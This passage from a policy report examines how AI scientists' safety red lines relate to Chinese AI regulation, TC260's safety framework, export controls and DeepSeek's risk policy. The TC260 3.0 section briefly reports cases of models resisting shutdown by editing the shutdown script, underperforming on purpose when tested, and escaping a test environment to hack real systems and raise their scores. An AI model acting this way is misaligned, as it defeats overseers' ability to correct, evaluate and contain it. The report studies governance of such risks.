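Companies can sign a weak pledge or none at all, but they can't opt out of regulation. If scientists persuade officials to write their advice into a rule, a company has to comply even if nobody there has heard of IDAIS. But officials may leave out what the scientists asked for, or put it in a document that companies are free to ignore.

### Who writes the rules

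In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Matt Sheehan identifies the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) as the key body for binding AI rules. The CAC has led in writing and enforcing them, and it also serves as the office of a Communist Party commission chaired by Cai Qi, Xi Jinping's chief of staff.

| Body | Role in AI policy | Known link to signatories |
|---|---|---|
| CAC | Writes and enforces binding rules | Zeng Yi co-led a report for a conference it organises |
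| TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee under the CAC | Writes technical standards and the AI Safety Governance Framework | Indirect, through Shanghai AI Lab |
| Industry ministry | Co-signs the CAC's rules and does much of the technical work | Wei Kai and Hu Naying work at its research body, CAICT |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Coordinates AI policy between ministries | Reportedly oversees CnAISDA, where Yao and Xue are leading figures |
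| Science ministry | Advises the leadership and funds research | Xue chaired its expert committee on AI governance |
| State Council | Issues the major development plans | Xue is an outside adviser |
| Commerce ministry | Controls exports of technology | None known |

Most of these links are to bodies that advise, study or coordinate. Sheehan notes that the Chinese people best placed to talk to Americans often have little real power at home, and this seems true of the professors too.

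Xue has the longest record as an adviser. In 2019 his committee at the science ministry published eight principles for AI, including "agile governance", which means adjusting the rules as the technology changes. Agile governance is now also a principle of TC260's framework. The phrase was in use abroad too, so TC260 may not have taken it from Xue, but he probably influenced how Chinese officials think about regulating AI. However, the principle is about how to regulate, and a government could follow it without testing models for biological risks.

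In November 2025, Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led a report warning of catastrophe for the World Internet Conference, which is organised by China's internet regulator, the CAC. They and about 40 other experts proposed international emergency procedures for suspending risky experiments and halting the deployment of models. But Concordia AI's AI Safety in China found that the official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI and didn't address its safety.

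### Three versions of the TC260 framework

TC260 published its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and has revised it every September since. The voluntary framework lists risks, pairs them with technical remedies, and advises developers, users and officials. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng calls version 3.0 a benchmark that regulators may follow when overseeing AI products.

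| Subject | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power | The same scenario, plus a new principle of preventing loss of control | Models may already deceive evaluators, hide abilities and refuse instructions |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Less detail than in 2.0 | Terrorists could use AI to acquire nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | Unskilled attackers gain cyber capabilities, and agents start attacks by themselves |
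| Self-improvement | Not part of the loss-of-control scenario | A sudden "leap" in intelligence | AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement |
| Open-weight models | No substantial discussion | Criminals could more easily train "malicious models" | Users can remove safeguards, and developers can't repair every copy |

SESEC's English edition, *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), dates the framework's first version to 9 September 2024. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that, according to the framework, nobody could rule out a future AI competing with humans for control.

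Version 2.0 has more practical remedies. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) points to circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, and to a new appendix under which humans keep the final decision. Version 2.0 also recommends that developers exclude sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles from training. For open-weight models, it proposes only better assessment of how flaws spread to other models built on them.

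*Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) quotes the drafters' warning that extremists could use AI to "design, manufacture, synthesize and use" such weapons. Training data often includes basic knowledge about them, and models can look up more with search tools.

By September 2026 the drafters were describing loss of control largely as a current problem. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) includes a box on cases from industry reports, in which some models refused to shut down and altered the shutdown script, others noticed that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, and others broke out of a test environment and hacked real systems to raise their scores. The last case sounds very much like the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face two months earlier.

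The preface to version 3.0 describes AI as already showing a self-accelerating trend, in which models improve themselves recursively. It calls for "attention and vigilance" over whether this will outrun human foresight and control. The Beijing red line on self-improvement is much stricter, and the preface would not require Z.ai to stop its own work toward self-improving models.

The drafters also want people to agree on rules for dealing with "catastrophic risks", but that passage sets no rules for companies to follow.

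### Did the wording come from the scientists?

The Beijing statement came out six months before version 1.0, early enough to have influenced it. Between the two, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in *Science*, warning of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue were among the co-authors, and Yao and Zhang sit on the academic committee of Xue's institute at Tsinghua. Anyone drafting a Chinese document on AI risk that summer could easily have read both the statement and the paper.

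The content also overlaps with three of the five Beijing red lines. Version 1.0's scenario includes self-replication and power seeking, and version 3.0 includes models that deceive evaluators. But researchers had discussed all three before IDAIS existed. The drafters also added self-awareness, which is not on the scientists' list, so they must have had at least one other source or ideas of their own.

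The 2026 Singapore Consensus by Bengio and colleagues has a section on assessing the risk of loss of control. It came out two months before version 3.0, but TC260 had been using the concept since 2024, so the overlap is very weak evidence of influence.

Version 2.0 of TC260's framework recommended filtering weapons data out of training sets seven months before the London statement addressed filtering. A Chinese company that starts filtering now could therefore be following TC260 rather than the scientists, and the scientists may have taken the idea from TC260 or from the same researchers TC260 relied on.

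The acknowledgements of version 2.0 suggest that companies helped to write the advice. Sheehan and Singer found Alibaba and Huawei listed there, along with leading research labs, universities and influential technical bodies close to the government. An Alibaba employee who worked on the framework would know its contents without a signatory's help. For version 3.0, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names two drafting bodies, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a data and technology centre under the CAC, but not the other research institutes and companies involved.

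Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Lab, wrote a commentary on version 2.0 for the CAC's website, in which he called the new aim of keeping AI under human control a "major leap". He had also co-written the paper on the 45-degree law, so he knew the red lines well. His commentary doesn't show that he wrote any of the framework, but it makes it hard to believe that people around the regulator were unaware of the scientists' ideas.

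### How advice becomes compulsory

TC260's frameworks have led to standards before. In January 2025, four months after releasing version 1.0 of its framework, the committee published a draft list of the standards needed to implement it. Standards on labelling AI-generated content were in force by October 2025. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does.

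Standards for frontier risks have not progressed as far as those for labels. Ten days after releasing version 2.0 of its framework, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks. The framework grades risks by how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. These criteria would suit a medical chatbot with millions of users, but they could easily underrate a model that could help someone make a pathogen if it has few users and an innocent purpose.

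TC260 has since set up an AI safety working group, WG9, which leads work on many of the new standards. Sheehan expects WG9 to become central to how the Chinese state deals with frontier risks.

Suppose Heron trains its next model on a large collection of virology papers. The framework advises against this, but nobody will check. If WG9 then writes a standard with a test for hazardous biological knowledge, Heron can still ignore it unless the CAC makes passing the test a condition of registration. Heron would then have to remove the papers or find another way to pass. The scientists' advice would affect Heron only once the CAC imposed that condition, and by then officials and company engineers would have rewritten the advice several times.

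Testing is also a weak point. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks. But Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data centre, says in the same report that China still lacks regular professional tests for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of a model's safeguards. Without such tests, regulators can't cover these areas in their spot checks.

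### What companies already have to do

| Measure | Legal force | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Model registration and tests before release | Binding | Political content |
| Ethics review of research | Binding | Research ethics |
| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | Official guidelines | Security and control of agents |
| Export controls, October 2026 | Draft, with registration of exports already compulsory | National advantage and security |
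| Comprehensive AI law | Under study | Undecided |

Registration is regulators' strongest tool because it applies before the public can use a model. The tests mainly cover political content, but Sheehan writes that in the past two years or so the CAC and the bodies under it have also taken up psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the risks of agents.

China's Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 would strengthen registration and security assessment, according to AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). The only specific risks the planners named were data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy. A stricter version of the current system could therefore create a lot of work for companies without addressing biological weapons or self-replication.

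Ethics review could reach a dangerous project earlier than registration can, because a committee looks at the research before there is a finished model. The science ministry led the early push for compulsory reviews in sensitive fields, including AI, but the industry ministry led work on the final regulation in 2025. How well the reviews serve the scientists' purposes depends on what the reviewers ask. A committee that checks only for consent and privacy could approve an experiment in self-improving AI without discussing who could stop it.

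The May 2026 guidelines on AI agents are closer to what the scientists want. In them, the CAC and other departments told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and named "operational loss of control" as a risk. They also said users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. A company could meet all of this with good monitoring and a stop button, at least for agents on its own servers.

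### The July talks and the export controls

In early July 2026 Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. The options included barring public release, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Such a ban would have been the most drastic measure yet on open-weight models. Limits on foreign access would do nothing to prevent misuse inside China, which suggests officials were thinking at least partly about who gets the technology.

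The draft rules followed on 16 October. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* ("Announcement No. 48 of 2026", issued with the science ministry) would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of banned and restricted exports. The public had until 15 November to comment, but one requirement took effect at once. Anyone who transfers a listed technology abroad, licenses it to foreigners or sells the Chinese company that owns it to a foreign buyer must register beforehand.

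Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reported that the restrictions would apply to models with more than 2 trillion parameters. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is above the limit, but models that are already open are exempt. If Moonshot published the weights of an equally large successor, it would get a licence automatically. It would be useful for officials to know about the release, but the automatic licence wouldn't involve a safety review. Size is also a crude measure of danger, since a smaller model with better training in virology could do more harm.

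CNAS's Vivek Chilukuri saw the draft as a potential shift away from China's long-standing support for open weights, but the exemptions suggest a smaller change. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), foreign customers could also keep using even restricted models over the internet, because the ministry does not count this as exporting the technology.

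Parts of the draft address misuse. The ministries would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict AI tools for finding software flaws. A ministry spokesperson told Xinhua that terrorists or other hostile groups could use the malicious-code technology against critical infrastructure, and that the aim was to keep AI under human control. How much this affects companies will depend on whether officials apply the ban to general-purpose models that are good at writing such code.

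National advantage explains other parts better than concern about losing control of AI does. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists proposed bans on exporting the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data and of agents that serve defence or government. Analysts consulted by the newspaper spoke of preventing core technologies from leaving the country. The same draft covers solar panels, which pose no risk of loss of control.

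No published account of the drafting mentions the scientists. In a published question-and-answer session, the spokesperson said the ministries had consulted research bodies, industry associations and the main companies beforehand. This consultation may have benefited the companies more than the scientists. In July officials were discussing a ban on public release, and in October they offered automatic licences for it. Between those dates Tang Jie publicly defended open models, but Xi also endorsed open source around the same time, and his endorsement probably had more influence.

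### The planned AI law

The State Council announced plans for an AI law in 2023, but the legislature's later plans were vaguer. In March 2026 the legislature promised only to strengthen its research on the subject, while the justice minister pledged to speed up both research and legislation. Xi called for new AI laws in July, and in August Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, told a UN meeting that China was accelerating its research into broader legislation. These statements are still far short of a published bill.

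Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, led one of two teams of scholars that drafted model AI laws. He wants a comprehensive AI law to let the State Council suspend the development or deployment of AI that threatens human survival, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. His essay making this case cites leading AI scientists on the danger of superintelligence, and is a clear example of a scientific warning turning into a legal proposal. But he acknowledges that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether the country needs a comprehensive law.

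### Scientists or leaders?

The case that scientists had influence rests mainly on timing. Experts put the risk of an AI competing with humans for control into an official TC260 document 22 months before Xi spoke publicly about the danger. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he warned about loss of control and said that AI should always remain under human control. Rebecca Arcesati, one of the specialists in DigiChina's *Forum*, called this his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. In January, he had raised the risk for future technologies in general.

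Xi also seems to have borrowed some of the experts' vocabulary. He distinguished between AI's inherent risks and secondary risks from its use, as TC260 had done in version 2.0 the previous September. This is fairly good evidence that technical drafters can influence what a leader says. But these drafters worked for the regulator, and the scientists' red lines do not include their distinction.

Version 3.0, in turn, took the most recognisable wording in its passage on preventing loss of control from Xi. The passage lists laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and ends with AI remaining under human control. Xi had used nearly the same list in Shanghai two months earlier, and much of it goes back to his remarks at a Politburo session in April 2025.

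It is less clear what Xi means by control. Arcesati points out that the word has long been common in Chinese policy and can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology. An essay in the Party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, treated human control largely as preserving human judgement and power. The commerce ministry used the same language to justify export controls. Any of these concerns could have led Xi to give the Shanghai speech, even if he had never read the IDAIS statements.

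Another explanation, from Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, is that Chinese leaders treated the safety of foundation models as a distant concern while Chinese models lagged behind. Now that those models are close to the frontier, leaders have reason to take the risks seriously and to show other countries that they do. Leaders were also worried about foreign models. The day before version 3.0 came out, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI cyber model could threaten China's critical infrastructure. Capable American models and the accidents of 2026 could explain much of version 3.0 even if Chinese scientists had signed no safety statements.

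CAICT's record counts against the view that signatures change institutions. Two of its staff signed the Shanghai statement, but four months later it published a 58-page report in which it gave loss of control "medium-low priority". CAICT ranked risks by severity, likelihood and how mature the technology was. Loss of control scored very high on severity but low on the other two, though CAICT recommended long-term monitoring and preparation. The signatories would object that this method delays action until the technology is mature, when it may be too late. The ranking predates the incidents of 2026, and CAICT may have changed its position since.

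The scientists and the experts around them probably helped to get loss of control mentioned in state documents. But leaders' concerns explain which rules companies must obey much better than the scientists' influence does, since the binding rules deal mostly with content and the new export rules mostly with national security and advantage. Neither censorship nor export policy requires a test of whether a model can copy itself to another server. If WG9 drafted such a test and the CAC made it a condition of registration, that would be much stronger evidence of the scientists' influence, especially if a signatory had helped to design it.

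## Risk management frameworks published by companies

China's regulators have not told developers when a model is too dangerous to publish, so companies that want such a rule have to write their own. DeepSeek did so on 3 December 2026, in a 12-page summary of its policy on "systemic risks". However, DeepSeek had written in an earlier guide to its models that it publicly releases all model weights under the MIT License, which lets anyone use and modify them.

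### Which companies have a framework

| Developer | Published framework | Date |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Summary of an internal policy, with conditions for releasing weights | 3 December 2026 |
| Z.ai | Framework for open-weight models, written with Concordia AI; does not commit the company | November 2026 |
| Tencent | None known, though it published a system card for Hy4 | – |
| Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot | None known | – |

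DeepSeek may not have been the first of the six companies to publish a framework, since the Future of Life Institute credits Z.ai with one. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) relays the narrower claim that DeepSeek's is China's first frontier risk policy designed for open-weight release.

The document may have been online for only a day. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a report by the news site Guancha (观察者网), said on 4 December that the file was no longer on DeepSeek's website, and included screenshots of the page from both days. The report gave no reason, and no other outlet seems to have confirmed the removal. DeepSeek may be correcting the file, but if it stays offline, outsiders will have to rely on saved copies and press reports to hold the company to its rules.

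### Four risks and three tiers

DeepSeek's policy covers four risks:

- Cyberattacks. The model could launch large-scale attacks or make them easier for criminals.
- Chemical and biological risks. The model could lower the barriers to making or using such weapons.
- Harmful manipulation. The model could use persuasion or deception to sway large populations or important decision-makers.
- Loss of control. People could lose the ability to guide, modify or shut down the model, for instance because it copies or improves itself.

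For each risk, DeepSeek's evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, an article for the business newspaper Yicai, that the second question matters because a model that can deceive people may not be inclined to.

DeepSeek approves a model's release on its own website and programming interface separately from the publication of its weights. Filters on DeepSeek's servers can block dangerous requests made through the website or interface, but the published weights don't include those filters. DeepSeek therefore turns the filters off when it tests any model whose weights it intends to publish.

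It then puts the model in one of three tiers for each risk by comparing it with the best open-weight models and with the leading models that companies offer only through their own servers.

| Tier | Ability in that risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, safeguards, consideration of a staged release, approval by the ethics committee |
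| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Red-line analysis that finds a safety margin, an internal record of that margin, approval by the ethics committee |

In the red-line analysis, analysts assess how close the model comes to an unacceptable outcome. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), the fullest account of the policy, lists what they must record about each harm: its severity and likelihood, how uncertain they are and why, how much this model adds to the danger, and how much it adds in combination with everything else. For L2 models, DeepSeek prefers safeguards that still work after release, such as those it builds in during training.

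DeepSeek will not release a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable. It can pause, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

### How the rules would treat one model

Egret, an invented DeepSeek model, is excellent at hacking and average in biology. It exploits 62 of the 100 software flaws in a test set. The strongest open-weight model exploits 45 and the best closed model 60, so Egret is L3 for cyberattacks. It scores 40 per cent on a test of laboratory planning, against 52 for the strongest open-weight model, so it is L1 for biology. It is also L1 for manipulation and loss of control.

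DeepSeek classifies each area separately and does not use an overall ranking, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) points out. Averaging the four results could hide Egret's hacking ability, because the model is mediocre at biology.

DeepSeek could put Egret on its website quite soon, with filters that block requests for attack code, but it would have to wait to release the weights. With the filters off, the evaluators find that Egret writes working attacks for anyone who asks. They also consider that a criminal gang with modest skills could run Egret on its own machines, where the company couldn't see how it was being used.

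If Egret breaks into single computers but can't find its way through larger networks, the analysts might conclude that it stays well short of the red line. They would record the margin, and the committee could approve publication. If Egret gets through a whole company network, DeepSeek could keep the model on DeepSeek's own servers or retrain it to be worse at hacking. A retrained version that exploits 55 flaws would be L2, and its weights would still need the committee's approval.

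This last step has a weakness, because retraining may only teach Egret to refuse, and users can undo that once they have the weights. Removing DeepSeek's server filters doesn't test whether users can do this, and no published account of the policy mentions the worst-case testing that the 2026 Singapore Consensus put first.

### Tiers that move with the competition

DeepSeek defines its tiers by comparison with other companies' models, so Egret's tier can change while Egret stays the same. In this invented sequence, Egret exploits 62 flaws throughout.

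| Month | Strongest open-weight model | Best closed model | Egret's tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 45 | 60 | L3 |
| April | 45 | 80 | L2 |
| July | 65 | 80 | L1 |

By July, DeepSeek could publish Egret after an ordinary assessment, although hospitals and power companies may be no better protected than in January.

There is a sensible argument for companies considering which models are already available. If a criminal can download a better hacking model, withholding Egret protects hardly anyone, and it deprives defenders of a tool they could run on their own computers.

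But the argument holds only if the first release was acceptable. If a careless rival publishes a model that crosses a red line, DeepSeek could publish a slightly weaker one as L1, without a red-line analysis, even though it might cross the same line. If all six developers adopted these rules, the least careful of them would loosen the checks on the other five. DeepSeek's own releases could also have this effect if it counts them among the reference models.

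Two models with similar scores may also have different strengths. Suppose the strongest open-weight model exploits 45 flaws and a new L1 model exploits 40, including 15 that the first one misses. Someone with both can exploit 60. DeepSeek's analysts are supposed to consider such combined effects, so the policy could address this problem, but only if they look for it in models already classed as unremarkable under the tiers.

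L3 will probably be rare for now, because Webster reported a gap between the leading open Chinese models and the American ones. A new DeepSeek flagship is more likely to be L2, at or above the level of competing open-weight models but below the closed ones. The committee's decisions about L2 will therefore matter more in practice than the strict L3 rule that made headlines.

### Where the text came from

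DeepSeek acknowledges one Chinese source. According to Guancha, DeepSeek's red-line analysis follows version 2.0 of the framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI. It takes from that framework five categories of red line and three considerations: deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability. DeepSeek has not committed to the whole framework, but no other main developer is known to have built any part of it into its own rules.

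The four risk headings more closely match the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 as a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. The Code lists four systemic risks that developers of the most capable models should always assess.

| DeepSeek | IDAIS red lines, Beijing 2024 | Shanghai AI Lab's tests, 2025 | TC260 framework, 2024–2026 | EU Code of Practice |
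|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Cyberattacks | Cyber offence | Cyberattacks by unskilled people and by agents | Cyber offence |
| Chemical and biological risks | Weapons | Biological and chemical risks | Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks |
| Harmful manipulation | None | Persuasion and manipulation | Cognitive warfare | Harmful manipulation |
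| Loss of control | Autonomous replication or improvement; power seeking; deception | Uncontrolled AI research; deception and scheming; self-replication | Loss of control | Loss of control |
| None | None | Collusion between AI agents | Many everyday harms, such as bias and data leaks | None |

The headings alone would be weak evidence, since most writers on frontier risk use similar ones. The wording underneath them is much more distinctive:

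- On weapons, both texts list design, development, acquisition, release, distribution and use, in that order.
- On manipulation, both refer to large populations and high-stakes decision-makers, and to persuasion and deception.
- On loss of control, both describe people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- On security, both name unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft of the model.

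The weapons list partly follows a natural order, because people design a weapon before they use it. Still, four such matches are hard to explain unless DeepSeek's drafters worked from the Code or from something based on it. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* (2026) reports that the drafters also call the dangers "systemic risks" that arise from "high-impact dual-use capabilities". The AI Act likewise ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities". DeepSeek's drafters may have found some of this wording in version 2.0 of the Chinese framework, whose drafters could also have read the Code.

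Even the relative tiers have a European precedent. The Code exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable open-weight model already exists. A framework that METR (2025) hosts on its website applies the same rule to the protection of unreleased weights. DeepSeek applied a similar comparison to the decision to publish. The comparison makes more sense for protecting weights, because a thief gains little by stealing a model that is worse than one he can download.

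The national framework looks like a less important source for DeepSeek's framework. In version 3.0, TC260 divides risks into those inherent in AI, those that come from its applications, and secondary effects on society, whereas DeepSeek sorts risks by the harm they do. DeepSeek's tiers also do not use TC260's criteria for grading risk, such as how widely people use a system.

### What the borrowing says about the scientists

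The scientists' red lines did reach DeepSeek, but only indirectly, through the framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI.

The red lines changed between the Beijing statement and DeepSeek's version. DeepSeek added manipulation. The Beijing line on cyberattacks covers systems that attack on their own, while DeepSeek's also covers models that help people attack. More importantly, the Beijing signatories said that no AI system should cross the lines. DeepSeek uses its red lines to decide which models to publish, and most of its conditions don't apply to a model that stays on DeepSeek's own servers.

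DeepSeek also had contact with a signatory, Brian Tse, through Concordia AI, the organisation he leads. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to assess its V4-Pro model, and Concordia AI published the results on 25 November, eight days before the policy appeared. Concordia AI was therefore working for DeepSeek that autumn, when the company was presumably also drafting its policy. This is a much closer tie than any previously on record for DeepSeek. But DeepSeek commissioned the work, so it may already have decided to take these risks seriously for its own reasons.

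DeepSeek had several possible reasons. The AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk also apply to open-weight models, and European customers may want evidence of testing. In 2024 DeepSeek signed the Chinese industry pledge, which includes taking "appropriate" safety measures when releasing open-source models. Officials had also spent the second half of 2026 discussing limits on exporting advanced models, which gave a company that wants to keep publishing its weights a reason to show that it can do so responsibly.

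American competitors are a less likely trigger. Yicai's report mentions that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a speed limit on self-improving AI. DeepSeek can hardly have written twelve pages and set up a committee in the next three days, though Amodei's proposal may have influenced its choice of publication date.

Yoshua Bengio, a founder of the dialogues, also chaired one of the working groups that drafted the EU Code. If DeepSeek copied from the Code, it may have picked up ideas there that the scientists share, without any help from the Chinese signatories. Similar wording is evidence of what DeepSeek's drafters had read, but not of why the company's managers wanted a policy or whether they will obey it when a launch is at stake.

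### The ethics committee

DeepSeek has set up an AI ethics committee to oversee the policy and approve the release of L2 and L3 weights. It has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. They come from management, security, legal, policy, model development, product and operations. The committee may invite outside experts when necessary.

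The size of DeepSeek's committee comes from Chinese law. The trial measures on science and technology ethics review, in force since December 2023, require a committee to have at least seven members, with a chair and vice-chairs. Because DeepSeek had a legal reason to form the committee anyway, its existence and size provide very little evidence about the influence of scientists' statements.

The committee's membership fits the law less well. The measures call for experts in ethics, law and the relevant technology, and for members from outside the organisation. DeepSeek's list, as reported, includes only its own departments, with outsiders as occasional guests. Either the summary leaves out the external members, or the committee does not meet the rules.

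A purely internal committee would also have a conflict of interest. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek keeps the teams that evaluate models separate from the teams that release them, which should make it harder to pressure an evaluator. But the product and operations departments, which presumably want launches on time, sit on the committee that decides. DeepSeek has not published the committee's members or how many votes a release needs, and no signatory is known to be a member.

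### What is missing

DeepSeek relies on experts, rather than fixed numerical limits, to judge how far a model is from a red line and whether that margin is large enough. Numerical limits would have drawbacks, since tests go out of date within months and engineers can train a model to do well on them. Without such limits, however, two honest analysts could reach opposite conclusions about Egret, and a manager in a hurry could prefer the more convenient one. The company could have combined both approaches, with a score that automatically triggers a delay and experts who decide what happens next.

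The policy doesn't appear to require an outside audit either. Concordia AI's assessment shows that DeepSeek is willing to let outsiders test a model, but the company could decide not to commission another. DeepSeek's record of the safety margin for an L3 model resembles the safety case that the Venice signatories wanted, but no one outside DeepSeek has to accept it.

DeepSeek now promises more disclosure than it used to provide. In September 2025, Digitimes relayed a South China Morning Post report that the company had evaluated its models for frontier risks without releasing any details. DeepSeek's policy now requires a model card for every general-purpose model. In this short document, the company must confirm that it followed the policy, name the risks it assessed, summarise the results and explain why it released the model. Outsiders can check whether it does so at its next model launch.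 They still won't see the full analysis behind an L3 decision, where they would have most reason to doubt the company.

The largest gap in DeepSeek's policy is its treatment of models that the company uses but hasn't released. DeepSeek aims to manage risk over a model's whole life, but the policy applies to the two channels through which it releases models to the public. By comparison, a November 2025 framework on METR's (2025) website has a section on risk reports for models used internally. Such reports matter most for loss of control, because a model can cause harm while its developers are still testing it. DeepSeek could use a model internally for months, even to help train its successor, before anyone proposed releasing the model and had to assign it a tier.

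## Safety testing and disclosure by Chinese developers

DeepSeek's policy promises a model card, with a summary of safety results, for every general-purpose model it releases. Chinese companies have rarely published such results. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, found safety test results for 31 of 857 models (3.6 per cent) that nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

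### What SemiAnalysis counted

The nine companies are the six main developers plus Baidu, MiniMax and StepFun. A release is among the 31 only if SemiAnalysis could match a published result to that specific model. A table of how often a company's latest model refused dangerous requests would be enough, but a statement on the company's website that it red-teams all its models would not.

| What the public could see | Releases | Share |
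|---|---|---|
| A safety result for the model, at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| A safety result for the model, but not by launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| Some safety disclosure, but no matching result | 13 | 1.5% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

The middle two rows come from subtracting the published figures. The 13 releases presumably came with general statements about safety.

The 3.6 per cent figure is a poor guide to how companies treat their most capable models, because many of the 857 releases are small or old. A tiny translation model from 2021, for example, does not need a bioweapons test. Alibaba's Qwen family alone has more than 460 members, many of them small models or variants of one another. If SemiAnalysis counted them as Alibaba does, they make up over half of the total. Suppose that 100 of the releases were flagships. The overall figure would be the same whether companies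 had published results for 31 per cent of their flagships, with all 31 results coming from that group, or for 10 per cent, with only ten coming from it.

The number of results published by the time a model launched is more informative, because it doesn't depend on the denominator. Nine companies published nine such results in more than five years. The scientists asked for evidence before release, which matters most for open-weight models.

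The count also covers only published test results, so the companies may have tested many of the 813 models to register them and given the results only to regulators. The law gives them little reason to do more. Zhang Linghan, a Chinese law professor, told an interviewer that the rules on frontier AI don't require regular red-teaming and depend mainly on researchers' ethics and on timely reports to the government. Jeff Ding, a political scientist, quoted the interview in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI.

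### Grades for the flagship models

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* avoids the problem of small and old models because its risk assessment grades cover only each company's current flagships. A panel of outside experts reads the companies' documents, research, benchmark results and survey answers, then grades each company from A to F in six areas. The institute averages these grades on a scale from 0 for an F to 4.0 for an A. The table gives the results from the *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, and the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July.

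| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Risk assessment, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | C+ |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | D+ |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | F |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | D- |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | F |
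| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | F |

All three Chinese companies failed risk assessment, the area closest to what the scientists asked of developers. The reviewers grade what companies have done, not promises. They look at whether a company tests its flagship model for dangerous capabilities, how hard it tries to bring those capabilities out, and whether it runs trials that measure how much the model helps people, like Heron's with the biology students. The other three criteria are independent review of the company's evaluations, testing by outsiders before release, and rewards for people who report weaknesses.

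In December, the same three companies got a D+ (Z.ai) and two Ds in this area. The drop since then doesn't mean they stopped testing. Anthropic's and OpenAI's grades also fell, from B to C+, so the reviewers probably expected more by July, when models were more dangerous. The panel also changed slightly, from eight members to seven.

Two Western companies, xAI of the United States and Mistral of France, got the same overall F as DeepSeek. Z.ai and Alibaba finished above both. They did best on current harms, an area that includes safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarking and military use. Each got a C-, just below Google DeepMind's C and well above Meta's D-. This fits Chinese regulation, which is strict about everyday harms and covers catastrophic ones much less. In December the reviewers had praised China's binding rules on labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents, which give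 its companies a stronger baseline than Western ones on some indicators.

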